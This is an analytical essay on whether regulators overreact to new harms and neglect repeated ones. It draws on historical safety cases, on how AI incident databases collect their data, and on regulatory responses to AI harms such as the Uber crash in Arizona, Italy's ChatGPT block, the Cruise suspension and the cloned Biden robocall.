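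A safety measure can be good value compared with other designs and still not be worth its cost. Brown and Savage (1996), in *The Economics of Double-Hulled Tankers*, estimated that in the most likely case the benefits of double hulls were only 20 per cent of the costs. Even when they assumed that double hulls would prevent every spill from collisions and groundings, and that each gallon would do as much damage as in the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the benefits were less than half of the costs. In accidents between 2001 and 2008, double hulls reduced the average size of spills by 62 per cent for tankers and 20 per cent for barges. These results don't justify the requirement, because Brown and Savage's most favourable case already assumed complete success. On their method, the requirement would be justified only if a spilled gallon did more than twice the damage it did in the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

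This is the best evidence of overreaction in these cases, but it applies to only one provision of the law, and the other provisions may have been well worth having.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Congress had no bill ready to pass, and the main official response came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The agency stopped issuing new operating licences for most of the following year, then required better training, clearer control rooms and additional instruments. The industry set up its own institute to inspect plants.

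A near miss preceded the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there also cut the cooling water. The plant was running at low power, and they noticed the problem in time. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged his company to warn other operators. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that no such warning had reached Three Mile Island.

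The licensing pause was costly, but taking months to find out whether other reactors had the same weakness is easy to defend, because people knew so little about how operators behaved in such an emergency. The permanent rules are harder to assess, because utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders well before 1979.

### Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act

British writers on regulation use the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 as their standard example of a law made in haste. Newspapers heavily covered several attacks, including one in Bradford in May 1991 that severely injured a six-year-old girl. The government rushed a bill through Parliament, and most of it was in force by August. It singled out four types of dog, including the pit bull terrier, as dangerous in themselves. Forster (2024), in *Is it time to reform the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991?*, notes that a court called it "a notoriously ill-conceived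 statute" in 2008. Parliament amended the Act in 1997 and 2014.

The harm in this case was familiar. Parliament had already legislated on ferocious dogs in London in 1839 and on dangerous dogs generally in 1871. The case shows that press coverage and a worried government can turn an old problem into an emergency. It cannot show that new harms in particular provoke hasty laws, because the Act, if it was an overreaction, was a response to a cluster of repeated incidents.

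The evidence on whether the Act worked is less clear than its reputation suggests. The rate of hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018, from 6.34 to 14.99 per 100,000 people. This is weak evidence that the Act failed, because most of the rise was among adults, the number of dogs may have changed, and a ban on four rare types could hardly have had much effect on bites by all the others. The ban was meant to prevent deaths, but there were only 69 in England and Wales between 2001 and 2021, with no upward trend, which is too few to show whether it saved anybody. When 10 people died in 2022, ministers responded by adding a fifth type, the XL Bully, so the problem still had their attention thirty years after the Act.

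Lodge and Hood (2002), in *Pavlovian policy responses to media feeding frenzies?*, compared dog laws across Western Europe. They agree that even one bite can force politicians to choose quickly under the right political conditions. But they argue that the response is not just a reflex, because a country's institutions still shape what its politicians do. In Germany, for example, both the federal government and the states introduced bans after dogs killed a six-year-old boy in Hamburg in June 2000. In 2004 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the federal import ban but struck down the federal breeding ban, because the power to regulate breeding belonged to the states.

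### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Earlier models had mechanical safeguards that prevented the beam from firing at the wrong setting, but the Therac-25 relied mainly on software. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and at least three died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

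The first patient, a woman in Georgia, told the operator that the machine had burned her. The hospital's physicist asked the manufacturer whether an overdose was possible, and its engineers said it was not. She had probably received 15,000 to 20,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a normal treatment. After the next accident, in Ontario, the company guessed that a switch was to blame, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch and announced that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a third hospital, in Yakima, Washington, reported a burn, the company replied that the machine could not have caused the injury and that the company knew of no similar cases.

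In March and April 1986, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine fatally overdosed two patients at a hospital in Tyler, Texas. The hospital's physicist and the operator worked out how to reproduce the fault, which occurred when someone corrected the treatment settings very quickly. The FDA declared the machine defective in May and demanded a plan to correct it, but hospitals kept using it with interim precautions. In January 1987, a different software error caused another fatal overdose at Yakima, Washington. After that overdose, the FDA recommended for the first time that hospitals stop using the machine until the manufacturer had made permanent changes.

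Computer errors causing radiation overdoses were a new kind of harm, and at first almost everyone underreacted. Before the machine went on sale, the company had assumed the software was sound and put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. Under Bayes' rule, someone who fully trusts such a figure can see several accidents and still look for another explanation. The virgin-risk conjecture does not cover these engineers, because they had considered the danger and ruled it out, as people who build a new technology may often do.

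The FDA was also poorly placed to notice a pattern in the Therac-25 accidents. American hospitals had no legal duty to report injuries from devices, so the agency depended on the manufacturer for information. After the accident in Ontario, it knew there was a problem but not how serious it was. Recognizing a recurring failure would have required seeing all the reports, since the accidents would look unexplained and unconnected to each hospital.

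### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX belonging to Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A new automatic system, acting on false readings from a single sensor, had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the model, ordered airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure. Boeing started to rewrite the software, and the 737 MAX stayed in service.

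In December 2018 the FAA's analysts estimated that, if the fault was not fixed, the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. A committee of the House of Representatives made the estimate public a year later, after an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX had crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the crash, and most other countries soon followed. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, three days after the crash, and did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

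The estimate does not settle whether the FAA's decision in December was unreasonable given what it knew then. If the 15 crashes would have been spread evenly over 30 years and an average fleet of 4,000 aircraft, the chance of another crash among the 350 or so then in service during a six-month wait for new software was about 2 per cent. Grounding a new airliner costs billions of dollars, and an official could have concluded that waiting was worth the risk.

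The official should have doubted the estimate. At such a low crash rate, the chance of any such accident during the aircraft's first 17 months in service, when even fewer of them were flying, would have been about 2 per cent, yet one had already happened. Either the first crash was very bad luck, or the true risk was much higher than the analysts thought. With such a short record, the second possibility deserved considerable weight, as did the system's dependence on one sensor. The FAA responded promptly to a first-of-a-kind accident, but its response was too weak.

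### The General Motors ignition switch

In the 2000s General Motors fitted some small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move it out of position, which shut off the engine and power steering and kept the airbags from inflating in a crash. An engineer had approved the switch in 2002 although it did not meet the company's specification. GM began to recall the cars only in February 2014. It first linked 13 deaths to the fault, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

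Over a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration received more than 260 complaints about General Motors cars switching off while moving, according to a *New York Times* count. In 2007 the head of the agency's defect assessment division proposed an investigation into airbags that had not inflated, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from the manufacturer. A panel decided that the data did not show a trend that justified an investigation. In 2010 the agency looked again and reached the same conclusion.

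The GM ignition switch case is the closest match to the claim that officials ignore recurring failures, although officials did look at the problem more than once. They had trouble because the stalling and the airbag failures were treated as separate problems. GM's engineers had classified the stalling as an inconvenience for customers, and staff at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) did not realise that turning off the ignition also turned off the airbags. A police investigator in Wisconsin had made the connection in 2007, and NHTSA had a copy of his report. GM had also quietly improved the switch without changing its part number, which confused anyone comparing older cars with newer ones that no longer had the fault.

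Once the link became public, GM paid the agency's maximum penalty of $35 million and later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case. Congress also tripled the maximum penalty.

### The space shuttle and the normalisation of deviance

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were supposed to seal the joint. Engineers had first found one damaged after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and found more damage on later flights. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that it would be too cold for the rings to seal properly, but their managers overruled them.

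After years studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed safety rules. Many people assumed that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule, and she had begun with a similar suspicion. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, engineers analysed it, found that a backup ring provided a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flight returned safely with slightly more damage, so they raised the limit again. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group gradually comes to treat a departure from its own standard as normal because nothing terrible has happened yet.

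Each safe flight was only weak evidence that the damage was tolerable. If each launch had carried a 4 per cent chance of disaster, 24 safe launches in a row would still have happened more than a third of the time. The flight data also linked the damage to cold, but nobody had set this out clearly. The presidential commission on the accident found heat damage to the rings on only 4 of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer, and on all of the colder ones. *Challenger* took off at 36°F.

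The same pattern led to the deaths of another crew. Pieces of insulating foam fell off the shuttle's fuel tank on most flights. The design did not allow for this either, but engineers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. On *Columbia*'s last launch, in January 2003, a piece broke a hole in the wing, and the shuttle disintegrated on its return. Vaughan had described the pattern in her book seven years earlier, so naming a problem may not be enough to prevent it.

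Her theory explains underreaction to repeated warnings better than boredom or forgetfulness does. NASA's engineers paid close attention to the damaged rings, and that attention made the risk seem under control. The shuttle case doesn't fit regulators well, though, because NASA was judging its own vehicle and no outside agency could refuse permission to launch. The theory applies more directly to a hospital or police force that uses an error-prone AI tool every day than to the agency that supervises it.

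### Why some crises change more than others

The most systematic comparison of such cases is *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen, Lori Bennear, Kimberly Krawiec and Jonathan Wiener. It contains ten case studies of how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that disguised inaction to thorough reform.

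While the project was under way, Balleisen (2014), in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, listed what seemed to separate significant change from the cosmetic kind:

- how much the government had already invested in reforms that had stalled;
- how severe the harm was, and whether there were clear villains and victims;
- whether people thought that the same thing could happen to them;
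- how persuasive a story advocates told about the crisis;
- whether several crises came one after another, which added pressure and gave policymakers time to improve their ideas.

The history of the oil bill supports most of the list. The *Amoco Cadiz* and Ixtoc spills were far larger than the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, but they polluted other countries. Severity alone did not guarantee a strong response either. Balleisen raised the possibility that the response to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster was limited or cosmetic, even though the disaster killed 11 workers and spilled far more oil than the *Exxon Valdez*. Thalidomide fits the third point less obviously. Most victims lived abroad, but President Kennedy could warn Americans that the drug might be in their own medicine cabinets.

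Balleisen also observed that change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, as governments work out the causes and then draft and apply the rules. Someone who finds no new law a year after an AI incident may be looking too early. Novelty is not on the list of factors, and the last factor implies that repetition makes real reform more likely. But historians and social scientists chose the factors knowing how each case had ended, and nobody has tested them by scoring a fresh set of crises and checking which led to significant reform.

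### How the choice of cases affects the answer

*Policy Shock* examines how regulation changes after a crisis, so most of its cases are ones in which it did change. Wiener and his co-editors acknowledge that cases chosen this way cannot show how often crises lead to regulatory change. They give counterexamples in both directions. Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy perhaps led to no significant change, and no crisis preceded the American acid rain programme. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, a study of the 1938 drug law, Carpenter and Sin (2007) complained that scholars constantly assert the link between tragedy and regulation but hardly ever test it.

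Stories of missed warnings have the opposite problem. Historians write about the ignition switch because the warnings turned out to be right. Suppose that a safety agency sees 1,000 clusters of complaints a year and that 10 of them come from a deadly defect. Even a good screening method that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags only a tenth of the rest would flag 108 clusters to investigate, only 9 of them from a deadly defect. An agency with the staff for 50 investigations would have to turn down more than half, and would sometimes turn down one that would have found a deadly defect. Almost any reader looking back at that refusal will think the danger was obvious.

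Warnings that officials heeded are harder to find than those they ignored, because no disaster followed and nobody held an inquiry. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide in the United States is famous because other countries had allowed the drug and it caused severe birth defects there.

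## What AI incident databases record

Researchers can avoid studying only famous cases by starting from a list that somebody else compiled. There are several public lists of AI incidents, but nearly all the entries come from news stories, so what the lists include depends heavily on what journalists chose to cover.

### How the main collections work

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, took the idea from aviation, where shared accident records have helped make flying safer. Aviation has specialists who investigate each crash, while the AI database depends on people submitting news stories, court filings and company statements through a web form. Its editors then decide whether each document describes a new incident or one already in the database. Atherton (2026) counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026 in *AI Incident Roundup*,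 which took the numbering to 1,618.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires each incident to be a specific event that would probably not have happened in the same way without the AI system. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, so the database usually excludes cases where a robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors classify evidence of a general pattern, such as statistics showing that a hiring tool disadvantages women, separately as "issues" unless the source identifies actual decisions.

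The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related stories into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then group those that seem to describe the same event. In early December 2026, AIM listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, 32 more than a day earlier.

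The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository works much like the AI Incident Database, with public submissions and editorial review. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) puts the number of AIAAIC entries in the hundreds.

The OECD's list is about twelve times as long as the AI Incident Database, mainly because it has different rules. It includes hazards, which its software defines broadly. The entries for the first two days of December 2026 included Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to human extinction and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The list also counts some events more than once. The software adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges that it is likely to list later articles as a separate event. On 2 December 2026 it listed Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over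 pirated books as an incident, more than a year after the company agreed to it. A case that stays in the news can therefore add several entries to the total, while an obscure one adds one or none.

### Why news-based counts favour new and dramatic harms

Journalists report what is surprising, so they are less likely to cover the hundredth case of something than the first. Atherton and McGregor warn that spectacular events are probably over-represented in their database, and that harms from ordinary administration may be under-represented. Grouping also hides repetition, because editors can file a repeat as a "variant" under the original incident, and they sometimes record many victims as one event. One entry from July 2026 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake, and the wrongful arrest of one person also gets one entry.

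Incident databases still record repeated harms. Atherton's 148 additions included 27 cases of scams and impersonation and 19 of errors in legal filings and other formal records, such as invented citations. Which repeats they record depends partly on where editors look. The same batch includes a cluster from Kosovo because Atherton searched the local press there for incidents that international media had missed. It also includes a Maryland woman's wrongful arrest in June 2021, after police allegedly relied on a face-recognition lead. A researcher using a copy of the database from 2025 would not have found that arrest, and could have mislabelled a later one as the first of its kind in the state.

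Trends are as hard to interpret as totals. Booth (2026) reported in *TIME* that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, but the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both could be true if journalists are writing much more about AI. Neither figure measures the rate of harm per use.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* comes closer to measuring whether attention fades. It sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. Repetition evidently doesn't always reduce coverage. But a theme's share can also fall because another theme grew faster.

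### The 2025 study of responses

Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Its editors had been tagging some reports as "responses" since 2023. The tag appeared on 163 reports about 48 incidents, or 5 per cent of all incidents.

The 5 per cent figure does not measure how often regulators acted, because the editors defined a response as a public, official one from whoever allegedly developed or deployed the system. A regulator's fine or recall order did not qualify. The editors also applied the tag loosely, and only 5 of the 163 reports met the definition. None of the five explained what the company would do differently. In the others, spokespeople answered journalists' questions, often by blaming somebody else, or victims, parents and legislators reacted to the harm. The figure therefore includes some reactions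 from public officials by accident and leaves out any that nobody tagged.

The clearest predictor of a response was not knowing who had made or used the system. Such incidents made up 9.4 per cent of the database but 29 per cent of the incidents with a response. About 15 per cent of them had a response, compared with about 4 per cent of other incidents. Four fifths of the incidents with an unknown maker or user involved deepfakes. One case, in which fake nude images of pupils circulated at a New Jersey high school, accounted for 21 tagged responses, including calls for new law. Richards and colleagues think people demanded action because the victims had no existing way to get redress. Part of the difference may be due to timing, because editors began tagging in 2023, when deepfake incidents surged. They may have tagged fewer responses to older incidents, many of which involved well-known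 companies.

Richards and colleagues also suggest, tentatively and on the thin evidence of two cases, that companies respond more seriously when the victim is an organisation. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages to the public, but it opened a formal inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation.

Existing law seems to have mattered more. Only seven incidents in which a company ran its own system and harmed its users had a tagged response. In three of these, public authorities held the company to account, sometimes under existing trading or data law. Most of the other responses were statements or small changes to the product.

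The prominent recurring types had few responses:

- Tesla crashes (41 incidents) belonged to the group in which one company both makes and runs the system, where responses were less common than average.
- Scams (44 incidents), almost all using deepfakes, usually had no identifiable culprit who could respond.
- Government use of AI, a third of it by police, had one tagged response. Detroit's police changed their face-recognition rules after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.
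- Large language models that other businesses had built into their own products had none.

These results are consistent with neglect but don't prove it, because a safety agency could have investigated every Tesla crash without producing a tagged response. News reports on those crashes also show that repetition can make criticism harsher. People usually blame the driver after a crash involving automation, but when Teslas kept hitting parked emergency vehicles, some journalists blamed the company, and one pointed out that this was the third reported case. The victims were also unusually sympathetic, so repetition may not be the only reason.

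### Correcting the counts

Abraham and colleagues tried to get more reliable information from the same database. They defined six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" to "rare and mitigated", based on rates. In the rapid expansion phase, for example, incidents are growing faster than use of the system.

To estimate the rates, they corrected the counts in three ways. They adjusted for reporting delay, since incidents in recent months are undercounted until the reports arrive. They divided incidents by a measure of exposure. They also used Google searches as a measure of public attention, to separate growth in harm from growth in interest. They then used statistical software to look for changes in the corrected series, and a set of rules to assign each month a phase based on how high the risk was and whether it was rising.

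#### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars provide a rare chance to check the method, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues took 75 incidents from the database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025. From 2019 onwards, California received between one and 22 collision reports every month. The database never had more than four incidents in a month and had none in 54 per cent of months. The method therefore classified more than half of the period as "no evidenced occurrence", although self-driving cars were having collisions throughout.

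The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a significant match.

Some of the mismatch arises because the database's series includes incidents outside California, such as Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona, and incidents involving Teslas that a human was supposed to be supervising. Even so, a researcher who counted only news reports would have missed most of the routine collisions, the repeated events that matter for the claim about neglect.

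Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database was flat, while incidents per million miles fell. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. The fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the data show no sign of rising risk but do not establish that risk fell.

They then argued that human experts could do better than the software with the same reports. They read through the Californian incidents and identified three points when the risk changed: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion by 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the official data. But they had already analysed that data when they acted as their own expert panel, and the history of the industry was well known. A fair test would give the reports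 to experts who had not seen the official data.

#### Deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Their results can't be checked against an official record of deepfake incidents because none exists. To estimate exposure, they counted the "stars" that users of GitHub, a software-sharing site, gave to eight deepfake tools, with less weight for older stars. This measures interest among programmers better than use by fraudsters, who may rely on commercial apps.

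After the corrections, the risk jumped in March 2022, a year before the raw counts surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues call this period "endemic and unmitigated". Under their own six-phase rules it would be "endemic and mitigated", because the risk was only moderately high and was declining slightly. They overrode the rules, arguing that no outside measure had been shown to produce a lasting reduction in risk. The override may be right, but the data did not establish whether governments had left deepfakes unmitigated.

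The study also found that the adjusted risk fell sharply after TikTok tightened its rules in August 2020, but stayed the same or rose after broader steps such as the EU's AI Act. The researchers infer that platform controls work better than general frameworks. The TikTok result is weak support for this, because the drop came in a period they classify as dormant, when there was little deepfake harm to prevent.

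Official responses to self-driving cars and deepfakes may also have differed because it was easier to identify who was responsible for the cars. Uber stopped its self-driving tests at once after the 2018 crash, and regulators knew which companies to call. Thousands of anonymous copies of deepfake tools were in circulation, and no agency could recall them. Richards and colleagues found the most public reaction where nobody knew who was responsible. Demand for action may therefore be strongest where regulators can do least, whether or not the harm is new.

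### The missing study

No public dataset appears to record both whether an AI incident was the first of its kind and what regulators did about it. The AI Incident Database's "variant" category is too narrow to cover most recurring harms. Since October 2026, the database's guide has defined responses to include action by regulators, courts and legislatures, which should help. An MIT tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of the database's incidents and label them as inside or outside the AI Act's high-risk categories. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor.

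A study of the claim would need to code at least the following.

| Field | What to record | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Harm and cause, in broad and narrow versions chosen before looking at responses | Adjusting the categories to fit the conclusion |
| Dates | When the harm happened, when the public learned of it and when officials acted | Treating a late discovery as a late event |
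| Place in the sequence | Number of earlier public cases, at home and abroad, and time since the last one | Treating the second case and the hundredth as alike |
| Severity and visibility | Deaths, injuries, losses, people affected and early news coverage | Confusing drama with novelty |
| Exposure | Miles, users or queries | Confusing wider use with greater danger |
| Official action | Which body acted, how, at what cost, with what legal force and whether it later reversed the step | Counting a warning and a ban as equal |
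| Existing rules | Whether a rule made after an earlier case already covered this one | Treating a harm that the law already covers as neglected |

The coders would need to search a fixed list of agencies, courts and legislatures for each incident before recording "no action". One group should classify the incidents without seeing the responses, and another should record the responses without knowing which incidents came first. News coverage needs a separate search, because the number of reports in the AI Incident Database is a poor measure of it. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped adding articles when the articles contained nothing new or when they ran out of time.

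Which incidents a database includes matters more than which details it records about them. Suppose officials act on 10 of 20 first cases but only 50 of 1,000 repeats, which makes them ten times as likely to act on a first case. The press covers every first case and every repeat that officials act on, but only 50 of the other 950 repeats. A database built from the news would then contain 100 repeats, half of them with an official response, the same proportion as for first cases. News-based data can therefore hide the neglect of repeats that the study is looking for, so the sample would have to come from court files, complaints and compulsory reports instead.

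Self-driving cars in California would be the easiest place to start, since the state already has data on collisions and mileage. The results might not apply to scams or chatbots, where reporting is often not compulsory and there is sometimes no company to regulate.

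## How regulators met AI harms that were new

No dataset links an AI incident's novelty to what officials did, so the best available evidence is a set of dated cases. Most of the eight hand-picked cases below are well known because a government acted, and two are included because no binding action became public. They are weak evidence of how often officials respond strongly, but they show how quickly officials moved, which powers they used and what they knew when they decided.

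### The pedestrian killed in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, but the software kept changing how it classified her, and Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. The employee who was supposed to take over was looking at her phone.

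Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey, who had encouraged Uber to come to Arizona, suspended its right to test there. He said the video of the crash was disturbing and raised doubts about Uber's ability to test safely. Arizona never lifted the suspension, and Uber closed its programme in the state that May.

The suspension fitted the evidence well. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles, and American roads see about one death for every 86 million miles. If the cars had been as safe as ordinary traffic, the chance of a death that early would have been about 3 per cent, so one crash was good reason to doubt their safety even before anyone had investigated. The order also disrupted little, because Uber had already stopped testing. Participants in the experiments on algorithms tended to generalise from one failure to others, but Ducey suspended only Uber, and Waymo and other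 firms carried on testing in Arizona.

The main criticism, that Arizona had done too little, came from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate. In November 2019 the board listed the state's insufficient oversight of testing among the factors that contributed to the crash, and recommended that Arizona require a safety plan before letting a company test. Ducey had quickly punished one company but had not changed the permissive rules it operated under.

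### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's public release, a software fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It affected about 440 people in Italy (Gupta, 2024, *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026*). On 30 March the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data immediately, and the company blocked access from Italy.

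The Garante had reasons for the nationwide stop beyond the exposure of 440 users' data. It said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models, that ChatGPT gave out false information about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after publishing a fuller privacy notice, adding an age check and giving Europeans a way to object to the use of their data in training.

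Blocking chatbots was also less unusual for the Garante than for other regulators. It had issued a similar order against the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023, and in January 2025 it blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek within days of it becoming popular. It treated DeepSeek much as it had treated Replika, which suggests it was following its own habits at least as much as reacting to novelty.

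The block gave economists an unusual chance to measure the effects of a hasty order. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the code that programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on GitHub before and after it. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, a loss of about one working day per programmer over the whole four weeks. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet restrictions. Their later analysis, of more than 36,000 users, found that less experienced programmers produced more and better code in the short term without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The block therefore did programmers little harm and may have helped some of them, though the study did not cover students, translators or other users.

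It is harder to say whether the benefit justified even a small drawback. Other European authorities opened inquiries without blocking anything, and their citizens got most of the same concessions from OpenAI. A firm deadline might have worked as well as a block. But OpenAI made those concessions within a month of the Italian order, and no one can know how long it would have taken without the order.

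In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI for training ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis" and for not being open with users, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) treats this as a sign that European privacy enforcement against generative AI has been mostly noise. The court's reasoning, published in May, was narrower. According to PPC Land, the court did not clear OpenAI but found that Italy had no authority to judge it, because OpenAI had since set up a base in Ireland and the Irish regulator had become the lead authority under European rules. The annulment therefore doesn't show whether €15 million was too much.

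### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. Its software then misread the collision and, as programmed, pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cars had dragged people before, but this was the first known case involving a robotaxi.

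California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days later. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise first showed its officials stopped before the dragging, which they learned about from another agency. They received the full footage on 13 October, so half of the apparent delay came from the company. A law firm that Cruise hired found that staff had meant to play the whole video instead of describing what happened, but a poor internet connection interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

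The risk alone did not easily justify an indefinite suspension. Cruise estimated that this sort of crash, with a risk of serious injury, might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its driverless cars were covering about a million miles a month, so the next one might have been ten months to eight years away, and a software update in November addressed the specific fault. But the estimate came from Cruise, and the DMV had just found that it could not rely on what Cruise told it. A regulator that depends on a company for its data has reason to respond severely to concealment even when the hazard is modest. The DMV also had earlier concerns, having asked Cruise to halve its fleet in August after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

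Cruise never got its driverless permits back, while Waymo kept operating in the same city. Cruise later paid a federal safety fine of $1.5 million and a criminal fine of $500,000 for a false report. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition. Critics of the suspension can fairly count the loss of a competitor among its harms, but it is hard to say how much of that loss to blame on the DMV, because the public, GM's management and Cruise's own board lost trust in the company at the same time.

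### The cloned Biden voice

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid for the clone. The state's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

Sixteen days later the attorney general ordered the company that had sent the calls to stop breaking the state's law against voter suppression. Two days after that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with "artificial" voices covers voices made by AI, so callers need the recipient's consent. Kingdon's idea of the ready-made proposal fits this case closely, because the FCC had opened an inquiry into AI and unwanted calls the previous November,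 and 26 state attorneys general had urged it to adopt this reading of the law days before the Biden calls.

The ruling added little burden, since it put no new duties on anyone already asking for consent. Its benefits are less certain, because a person willing to impersonate a president before an election may not worry much about telephone consent rules. The FCC also fined Kramer $6 million, or between $240 and $1,200 a call. That is far more than any harm to each voter, but a fine for deliberate deception has to deter people who expect not to be caught.

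The courts then weakened part of the response. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all charges, including voter suppression. A week later the Supreme Court held, in an unrelated case, that federal district judges need not accept the FCC's interpretation of the 1991 law. The FCC's ruling on AI voices is still in force, but district judges may now disagree with it.

The January 2024 robocall in New Hampshire was a first only in a limited sense. In 2019 the press reported that criminals had used a cloned voice to trick the head of a British energy firm into sending them €220,000, and a faked recording of a party leader circulated just before Slovakia's election in September 2023. Neither led the FCC to act. The New Hampshire call differed in that it deceived American voters and imitated the president's voice.

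### Claude Mythos and two American orders

The next case arose from a model's abilities, before anyone had been hurt. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. According to Bracy's *AI risks are here* (2026), governments were turning back towards regulation by June, partly because of the model. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told federal agencies to strengthen their cyber defences and set up a voluntary scheme. Under the scheme, developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

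The order binds agencies, not companies, and states that nothing in its section on advanced models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dropped a previous version after objections from industry, CIO Dive reported. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argued that the result showed that those who want faster AI development still had the upper hand. It also questioned why the Treasury would lead part of the work while offices with more cyber expertise would only be consulted. But an industry specialist quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* argued that voluntary review was "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

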